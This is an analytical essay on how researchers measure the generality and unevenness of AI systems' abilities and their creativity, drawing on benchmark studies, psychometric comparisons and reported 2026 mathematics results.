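Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which models' scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve many abilities separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as different theories of human g can imply the same table of correlations.

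Epoch AI's own data contain a hint of the contingent world. The first component captured about half the variance in a large set of benchmarks. A second, much weaker component separated models good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. The five models at the first extreme were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on models that can write software independently, and this apparently did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence because it was only borderline statistically significant and the researchers had to estimate many missing scores.

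Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that they haven't trained for, and seeing whether the scores follow general capability. It adds that outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this kind of test when they adapted three tasks that psychologists use to examine basic mental abilities, and gave them to ten models:

- In Raven's matrices, the model got the puzzles either as images or as text.
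- In a spatial memory task, it searched boxes for hidden tokens without opening any box needlessly. The researchers supplied a record of its earlier moves, so it had to use the information but not remember it.
- In a card-sorting task, it had to discover whether to sort by shape, colour or number, and notice when the rule changed without warning.

The models' combined scores on the three tasks correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. This is roughly what the deep view predicts, since developers are less likely to have trained models for these tasks than for well-known benchmarks. But scores on the image version of Raven's matrices barely correlated with the benchmark average (0.09). In people, tests of this kind are among the best single indicators of g.

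This difference from people would be important if it held up, but ten models are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.50 to 0.97 for the first correlation and −0.57 to 0.68 for the second, so the two could be equal. The models may also have failed more at seeing the patterns than at reasoning about them. People did better with images (81% correct in earlier research) than with text (about 44%), while the models generally did better with text. On the spatial memory task, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 in one comparison when the researchers added a text description to the image, although the text added no information.

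Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tasks were harder for people and for models. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreement with people was about as high as agreement among people. For the other eight models, it was close to zero or negative. Two models can therefore score similarly on the general factor even if the versions that are hard for people are also hard for only one of them.

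Which explanation is right, the deep or the contingent, affects whether abilities will keep rising together. If the deep explanation is right, they should, because improving one ability means improving the ability behind them all. If the contingent explanation is right, then, as Epoch AI points out, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, and progress stays general only while they have the money and the reason to work on everything at once. If a company then decided that its customers needed only programming and mathematics, its next model could be far better at both and no better at law.

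## How uneven a single AI system's abilities are

A general factor across AI systems doesn't show how even any one system's abilities are. The ADeLe Team, which profiles AI systems, points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that nearly all models share or lack, because it explains none of the differences between them. Contrary to the team's view, crediting LLMs with only one to three underlying capabilities is consistent with calling them jagged, because the factors describe how models differ from each other, while jaggedness is unevenness among a single model's abilities.

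To measure how much a system's abilities vary, researchers have to test many of them and put the results on a common scale. Raw scores can't be compared directly, because 80% on a vocabulary test and 40% on a puzzle test may only mean that the vocabulary test was easier. Most researchers use human performance as the scale.

Human expectations are also why jaggedness matters in practice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier", in which 758 consultants used an AI model in their work. The model greatly improved their results on work within its abilities, but worsened their results on another task that was about as hard.

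### A checklist of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC theory into a checklist of ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points divided among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The questions, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, resemble those psychologists give people. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult on everything in the list.

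| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Another version of the paper gives GPT-5 a score of 58%. Neither model scored a point for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. In one such question, the system must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. In memory retrieval, both models produced ideas fluently but got none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts.

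GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on every ability, yet its scores are slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points against 2.7. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress made the system more uneven, because the average score limits how large the standard deviation can be. On a scale from 0 to 10, the limit for an average of m is √(m(10 − m)), which is 4.4 for GPT-4's average of 2.7 and 5.0 for GPT-5's average of 5.7. Both models reach a little over 60% of their limit. The limit is highest when the average is 5 and falls to zero when it is 10, so a system with top scores on every ability would look perfectly even.

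A system that reached the top of the checklist's scale could still have very uneven abilities beyond it. GPT-5 gets 10 points for knowing the mathematics an educated adult knows, and would get no more for proving new theorems. The checklist measures where a system falls short of people, not how far it exceeds them. Strengths can also make up for weaknesses in the total. A person who lost only the ability to form new memories would score 90% but might be unable to live alone.

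### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed measuring human performance directly. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Their protocol has three stages:

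1. Researchers test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training. A third party checks the tasks and results.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the researchers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

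Burnell and colleagues have so far only proposed this. The three profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems, and they say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

They describe a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty as having significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would have such a weakness too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If scores followed the normal curve and every pair correlated at 0.5, the chance would be 1 in 11. (Each score can then be treated as its own random number minus a random number shared by all ten. All ten scores are above the median only if the shared number is the smallest of the eleven, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest.) On these assumptions, about 91% of adults would have at least one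 significant weakness.

The standard is still useful for deciding whether a system can replace people in general, since an employer can find someone else for work that one person does badly. But a system that fails that standard may be no more uneven than an ordinary person.

### A number for jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index that reduces a profile to one number. For each task i, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They then limit the result to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman score doesn't swamp the rest. If z′ᵢ is the limited score, z̄′ the model's average and N the number of tasks, the jaggedness index is

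J = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²].

J is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. A model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task has a J of 0.

The worked example uses AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's grid puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
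| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. It is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model's abilities are more even because it improved most on the task where the older one was weak.

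Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to illustrate the method, but we can compare them with what we'd expect from people. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, the gap between a person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 1. About 0.3% of people would have a gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and about 7% would have one as large as Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro's unevenness on these two tests is therefore unusual but well within the human range.

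That comparison depends on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from students who are already exceptional at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would almost certainly reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise J to 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one.

The tests' ceilings also affect J. A system that answered every question correctly would have z-scores of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC, so its J would be 0.47. It would count as somewhat jagged because perfect scores are rarer among the people who took AIME than among those who took ARC.

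### An IQ test for language models

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2024 an adapted version of the Wechsler adult IQ test, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. The human average for each broad ability is 100, with a standard deviation of 15. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 141 in verbal comprehension and 150 in working memory, but 58 in perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and patterns.

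The gap between GPT-4o's best and worst scores is 92 points, or 6.1 standard deviations. In the study of 444 people who took six tests of executive function, the average gap was about 2 standard deviations. GPT-4o's three z-scores are 2.73, 3 (capped from 3.33) and −2.80, which give a J of 2.67 in Morris and colleagues' formula. The highest J that three scores can produce with this cap is 2.83.

Some of the models were also very uneven within a single broad ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the average person on a perceptual subtest about balancing scales, but scored in the bottom 0.1% on one that asks what is missing from a picture. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher than 99.9% of people in general information, but only at the 9th percentile in vocabulary. A psychologist who saw such results from a person would suspect a scoring mistake. The broad abilities group skills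 that go together in people, so a model's average score on one may not measure anything coherent.

A high score may also mean something different for a model than for a person. The Wechsler test measures memory partly by having a person repeat a list of digits read aloud. When a model gets the list as text, the digits remain in its input while it answers. The spatial memory task that Haznitrama and colleagues used also didn't require the model to store anything. GPT-4o's score of 150 is therefore good evidence that it can copy and rearrange digits, but weak evidence that it has an exceptional memory.

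### Human tests and human experts

All these measures compare AI with people, and the main objection to them is that people are bound to look smooth by that standard. An IQ test sets the average score for each ability at 100, so the average person's profile is flat by definition. People recognise faces in an instant and need minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers, but human norms don't show this unevenness because nearly everyone shares it. Morris and colleagues accept this point, calling jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric" and counting a model as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys as people.

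A test designed around LLMs would make people's abilities look uneven. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built something close to such a test, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) benchmark, because models had reached the top of the Wechsler memory scale. The Wechsler scale's lists stop at eight or nine items, while the AIQ's go up to 1,600. A person who heard each list once would fail almost all of the longer ones, but would have little trouble identifying the missing parts in the AIQ's incomplete pictures.

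The objection shows that a system is jagged only in comparison with another kind of mind. The measurements are still useful. A hospital deciding whether to let an AI system schedule operations, for example, needs to know where the system falls short of the people who do the job now. But we can't infer from a high J that a system's abilities are poorly organised or that its competence isn't real.

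The philosopher Daniel Kilov takes the objection further by denying that people are as flexible as they look. In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), he collects evidence that human expertise is narrow. Surgeons who master one procedure don't carry the skill over to closely related ones. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, better players found it harder to adapt than weaker players did.

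People often fail to apply an idea to a new problem even when they have just learned it. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The same idea solves this problem, since weak rays can be sent from several directions at once. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people found this solution without being told that the story was relevant. In another, everyone who was told found it.

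Kilov concludes that AGI might be an "archipelago of experts", a vast collection of specialised modules with no unifying principle. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that true intelligence does more with less, by applying a few general ideas to many problems. Kilov answers that if we accept narrow expertise as intelligence in humans, to be consistent we must also accept it in machines.

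His evidence shows that people's strengths are narrow, but not that people have severe weaknesses. The radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo, but apparently no worse. Experts usually have ordinary ability outside their field, while GPT-4o scored below 99% of people in perceptual reasoning. The bridge players are closer to the pattern in AI, since their skill made them worse at a slightly different game. Many of these studies also concern skills that take years of practice, so they don't contradict the correlations among general mental tests.

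A system with a million specialised modules could still have very even abilities if its developers supplied equally good modules for every kind of work. Any unevenness would depend on which modules they left out.

### Scales based on what tasks demand

If the trouble comes from human norms, one solution is to measure what a task demands rather than how many people can do it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed 18 such scales, covering reasoning, attention, several kinds of knowledge and other demands. Each scale has a written rubric for levels from 0 to 5 and above. For example, a puzzle about what someone will believe after another person secretly moves her marble may be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

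The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they used only the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand and found the level at which it would succeed half the time.

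Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences on this measure. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models or people took the test.

Some apparent jaggedness disappears when researchers control for difficulty. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research, reports that one model can score above 90% on an easy test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one. The difference comes from the tests' difficulty, but someone who saw only the scores might think the model had a strange gap in its reasoning. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists collapse on harder problems as one form of jaggedness, alongside cases where larger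 models do worse than smaller ones and where more reasoning steps lower accuracy.

Differences between abilities still remained. Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues profiled, up to OpenAI's o1, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason in steps were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though the last result rests on only about 300 questions.

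The scales can also predict failures. If a task demands level 4 of an ability and a model is at level 2, the model will probably fail however good its other abilities are. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to use a question's demands to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 84% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell as tasks became less like those in the training data, to 81% for new kinds of task and 75% for entirely new benchmarks.

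These scales depend less on human norms but still reflect a human viewpoint. People chose the 18 dimensions, partly from research on human psychology, and the scale for task size is based on how long a competent person would need. Comparing abilities also still depends on the judgment of the people who wrote the rubrics. A model at level 5 in logic and level 3 in understanding minds is uneven only if a level means the same on both scales.

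The choice of dimensions can considerably change how uneven a system's abilities appear. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed because they consider them not very informative for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues give them 20 of their 100 points, of which GPT-5 got 7. Leaving them out would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 63% (50 points out of 80). The first version of the demand scales covers only text, so it can't reveal the weakness with pictures that dominated the IQ results.

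### Which gaps have closed

Lists of things AI can't do go out of date quickly. In July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* listed ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, among lasting human advantages, citing a 2025 source in which the best AI score was 4.9%. OpenAI's o3 had scored 3.0% in May 2025. OpenAI's own table from September 2026, 16 months later, gives its GPT-6 Astra 95.0%, so a weakness that had looked fundamental almost disappeared on this test. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends, a finding that AI can't do something needs retesting on each new model.

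There is a selection effect in such lists. Chollet designed ARC to be easy for people and hard for AI, and researchers lose interest in a test of this kind once models pass it. The best-known gaps at any time are therefore the ones that haven't closed yet. A fixed set of tests gives a fairer picture, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used the AIQ benchmark to compare six versions of Google's Gemini. These are the results for three of them on the reasoning subtests:

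| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| The same kind of puzzle in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

The newest model solves the algebra puzzles equally well in words and in pictures, but Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasise how much faster the models learned to solve them in words, and suggest that a limit in the models' architecture may be the cause. They also say that organising what is in a picture "remained largely stagnant". That fits the later results less well than those up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still scored 53% on missing parts. The trend since then is upwards, though the final score is uncertain because it is based on only 49 pictures (the 95% interval runs from 65% to 90%).

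The gap between the best and worst of the nine AIQ subtests fell from 67 percentage points in the oldest model to 20 in the newest. Much of this narrowing was inevitable because the newest model scored at least 97% on seven subtests, which left almost no room for higher scores. Its strongest abilities may have kept improving beyond what the test could measure. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark probably won't be sensitive enough for future models.

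The gaps that are closing more slowly have something in common with the missing-part pictures, which require a system to notice exactly how a scene fits together. Reading an analogue clock, which Stanford's *AI Index* recorded as a weakness in 2026, requires something similar. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report* also lists weaknesses in some kinds of counting, spatial reasoning and recovery from errors in longer tasks. Training may explain part of the difference in how fast the gaps close. A program can generate algebra puzzles and check the answers, whereas the AIQ researchers had to remove part of each picture by hand.

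The inability to learn from one session to the next is a different kind of gap, because more practice on similar questions may not close it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, although GPT-5 was far better at mathematics and reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues list no models later than GPT-5 on their project page. A system whose underlying network doesn't change while people use it can excel at everything it learned in training and still retain nothing from yesterday's conversation.

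A developer can get round this by having the system save notes and reread them. Whether that closes the gap depends on what we are measuring. The notes would count in the tests Burnell and colleagues propose, which cover the whole system, including any built-in tools, but not in Morris and colleagues' basic index, which compares the model alone with people who have no tools. Notes are enough for remembering a shopping list or the plot of a novel. They are less useful for learning that people can't put into writing, as when a new employee gets better at a job over several months.

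## Creativity and reasoning in people and in AI systems

An AI system that reasoned very well but rarely had an original idea could check a scientist's work but not do the scientist's job. How likely such systems are depends partly on how separate creativity is from reasoning. The two are surprisingly separate in people, and researchers have looked for a similar split in LLMs.

### How psychologists test creativity

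Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both new and appropriate to its purpose. Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different and original answers to an open question. In the alternative uses task, people list uses for an everyday object, and scorers count the answers and judge how unusual they are. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares people with LLMs by asking for uses of a rope.

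In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), people try to write ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program estimates the distance in meaning between each pair of words and averages the distances. The pair "cat" and "thimble" would score higher than "cat" and "dog."

The DAT is quick and needs no human judges, but it mainly measures novelty, according to *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026). Someone who picked ten random words from a dictionary might score well without thinking creatively. The paper therefore compares LLMs with two uncreative programs, one that picks random words and one that exploits the scoring rule. LLMs' training data may also include descriptions of the test, so *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) uses two versions of the instructions, only one of which names the test.

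### Intelligent people with few ideas

In people, scores on these tests correlate only weakly with intelligence. Kyung Hee Kim's *Can Only Intelligent People Be Creative?* (2005) pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.17. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig et al., 2021) pooled 112 studies and found 0.25. Ordinary mental tests correlate with one another about twice as strongly.

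With a correlation this weak, many brilliant reasoners may have few ideas. Suppose the correlation is 0.25 and scores follow the normal curve. People 3 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence will then average only 0.75 standard deviations above the mean in divergent thinking, and about 22% of them will be below the mean. With Kim's figure for the correlation, about 30% will be.

Some psychologists have proposed that creativity requires a minimum level of intelligence, usually an IQ of about 120, and that more intelligence adds little. Kim's analysis didn't support this. A threshold can also seem to exist when there isn't one, because IQs vary less among people above 120 than in the whole population. If IQ and creativity have a correlation of 0.25 across the whole population, and the relationship is the same at every level, the correlation will be only about 0.10 among people above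 120.

In the study of mathematically precocious children, overall ability still predicted doctorates and university posts within the top 1%. This is also evidence against a threshold, at least for achievement, but a university post only partly measures original work.

### Divergent thinking in language models

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the Divergent Association Task when it always chose the most likely next word. GPT-3.5 scored above the human average. Letting the models choose less likely words raised the scores of all except GPT-4, but made their answers less stable.

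*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026), a much larger comparison using answers from 100,000 people, found less favorable results for the models. The best models outscored the average person, but the more creative half of participants had a higher average score than any model. If scores follow the normal curve, that half's average is 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, so no model would outscore more than 79% of people. The most creative tenth outscored the models by even more.

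*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the research as contradictory, with people ahead in some studies and machines in others, and attributes this to differences in method. It also criticises simple comparisons between humans and machines, and compares LLMs separately with more creative and less creative people.

The comparison with the most creative people matters more for forecasting, because a small share of people produce much of the original work in science and the arts. But listing unrelated nouns is very different from developing a scientific idea, so a model's DAT score is weak evidence of its ability to do research.

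### Research ideas before and after testing

Si and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to real research in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, to write and review project ideas. The reviewers, who weren't told whether a person or an LLM had written each idea, judged the LLM's ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

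The LLM could draw on far more attempts than an expert could make for a single proposal. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each carried out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores for the LLM's ideas fell much further than scores for the experts' ideas. These are the changes on a 10-point scale, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports them:

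| Measure | LLM ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, the LLM's ideas scored higher than people's on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but that difference wasn't statistically significant when the researchers compared individual ideas. The LLM therefore lost its lead, but the results don't show that its ideas were clearly worse.

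A reviewer of a proposal has to guess whether an unfamiliar method will work, and sometimes an idea looks new because specialists already know not to try it. Blind ratings of proposals may therefore overstate how original an AI system is in any useful sense. Using LLMs as judges might make this worse. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which paper reviews written by LLMs focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts' reviews.

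### How training can narrow a model's answers

An LLM starts as a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Rewarding it for preferred or correct answers then makes those answers more likely and others less likely. This could make the model better at reasoning but less original.

A common method gives each answer y a reward r(y) and penalises the model for moving away from the base model. If the method works perfectly, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

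p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is its probability in the base model and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives a story a conventional opening 60% of the time and an odd one 40% of the time. People who compare the two prefer the conventional one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1 in reward under the usual model of preferences. If β is 0.5, the trained model will use the conventional opening 92% of the time. Many readers liked the odd opening better, but they will now rarely see it.

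*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found this kind of narrowing. When asked for a random number, models with the further training chose 7 more often than other numbers. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, they became almost fully predictable in some situations. In creative writing, they favoured pleasantness over originality. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

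That would be a difference from people, in whom intelligence and divergent thinking are weakly but positively related. But some of these tasks reward unpredictability, which a random process can produce without creativity. AGC-Bench found a general factor in creative work, which suggests that skill at one kind of creative task usually goes with skill at others, so the result for random numbers may not extend to useful ideas.

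Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied models trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. They looked at both a model's accuracy and the range of problems it could solve at all. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

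Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% across the two problems, compared with 3.5% for the base model. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. They did find new patterns of reasoning when a model learned from a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if it follows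 a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit may matter little for long pieces of work. If a base model gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 90% of the time, its chance of completing the proof is 0.9^1000, or about 1 in 10^46. If training raises the success rate to 99.9% per step, that chance becomes 37%. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it would never have completed the proof. Narrowing a model's choices at each step can therefore let it produce things that no one has seen before.

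### Open problems in mathematics

Solving an open problem is better evidence of originality than a high rating, provided the problem is really open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding these solutions was useful but involved no original mathematics.

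A year later, Bloom helped design a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 open conjectures that he chose for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All attempts together cost over $220,000.

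One of the extra solutions uses a simple idea that had been overlooked. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree with k points, if n is at least k.

Astra's proof counts the ways to put all n points in order and then pick a later point that an edge joins to the first one. In a graph with m edges, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this. The main step of the proof shows that if the graph doesn't contain a particular tree with k points, there can be at most (k − 2)n! ways. So

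2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than this must contain the tree. Mathematicians had proved many special cases of the conjecture without finding this argument, which Adamczewski and Bloom call surprisingly short and elegant.

Astra also solved some problems in more than one way. It proved one conjecture in all four attempts, apparently using three distinct arguments. It disproved another conjecture six times, also using three distinct arguments, but its two disproofs of a third conjecture were essentially the same. This is some evidence against the worry that training leaves a model with only one approach to a problem, though Bloom had made only a first inspection of the proofs.

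On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is roughly one published family for every 11 problems, although a family may not correspond to exactly one problem.

No one had independently verified the collection when it appeared. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error caused the withdrawals, and the company also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at that stage, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719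 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 20 November that none of the AI results with Lean proofs had needed retraction so far, while several without them had. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release.

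The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

A model that can do this sort of work has produced new, correct arguments, including some that specialists had sought for decades, so "able but unoriginal" doesn't fully describe it. But an argument can be new as a whole even if none of the ideas in it are new.

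### Recombined ideas and new ones

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Much of AI's record so far looks like recombination. For example, one of ten results that OpenAI published in August showed that some groups (structures that mathematicians use to study symmetry) can't be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way.

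Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI's press release had claimed there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

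Experts have described several later results in similar terms:

- **A weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis (October).** The mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof used many things that people had toyed with but had not managed to put together.
- **The existence of Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics (October).** OpenAI's proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. A committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November, though its members don't claim to understand the whole proof.
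- **A conjecture about the limits of quantum computers (November).** Stanford researchers who worked through a proof based on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 said that it wove known ideas together in a completely new and more complicated way, 72news.ru (2026) reports, citing *New Scientist*.

People also make discoveries by recombining ideas, but they often fail to notice that an idea they know would solve a new problem, as in Gick and Holyoak's fortress experiments. A system that has read most of the mathematical literature and can try thousands of combinations without getting bored may be better than any person at noticing such uses. Noticing them is a real kind of originality, although it depends on someone having supplied the ideas to combine.

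Some proofs may contain newer ideas. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information) (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). But this was her reaction on the first night, when she also found the paper almost impossible to read.

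Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof worked quite differently from the October one. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, says that as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to the deep search that the computer Deep Blue used to win at chess. Zador isn't a mathematician, and his maps of the proof come from automated analysis. He and Keating could both be right, since a proof can combine known kinds of mathematics in an unfamiliar way.

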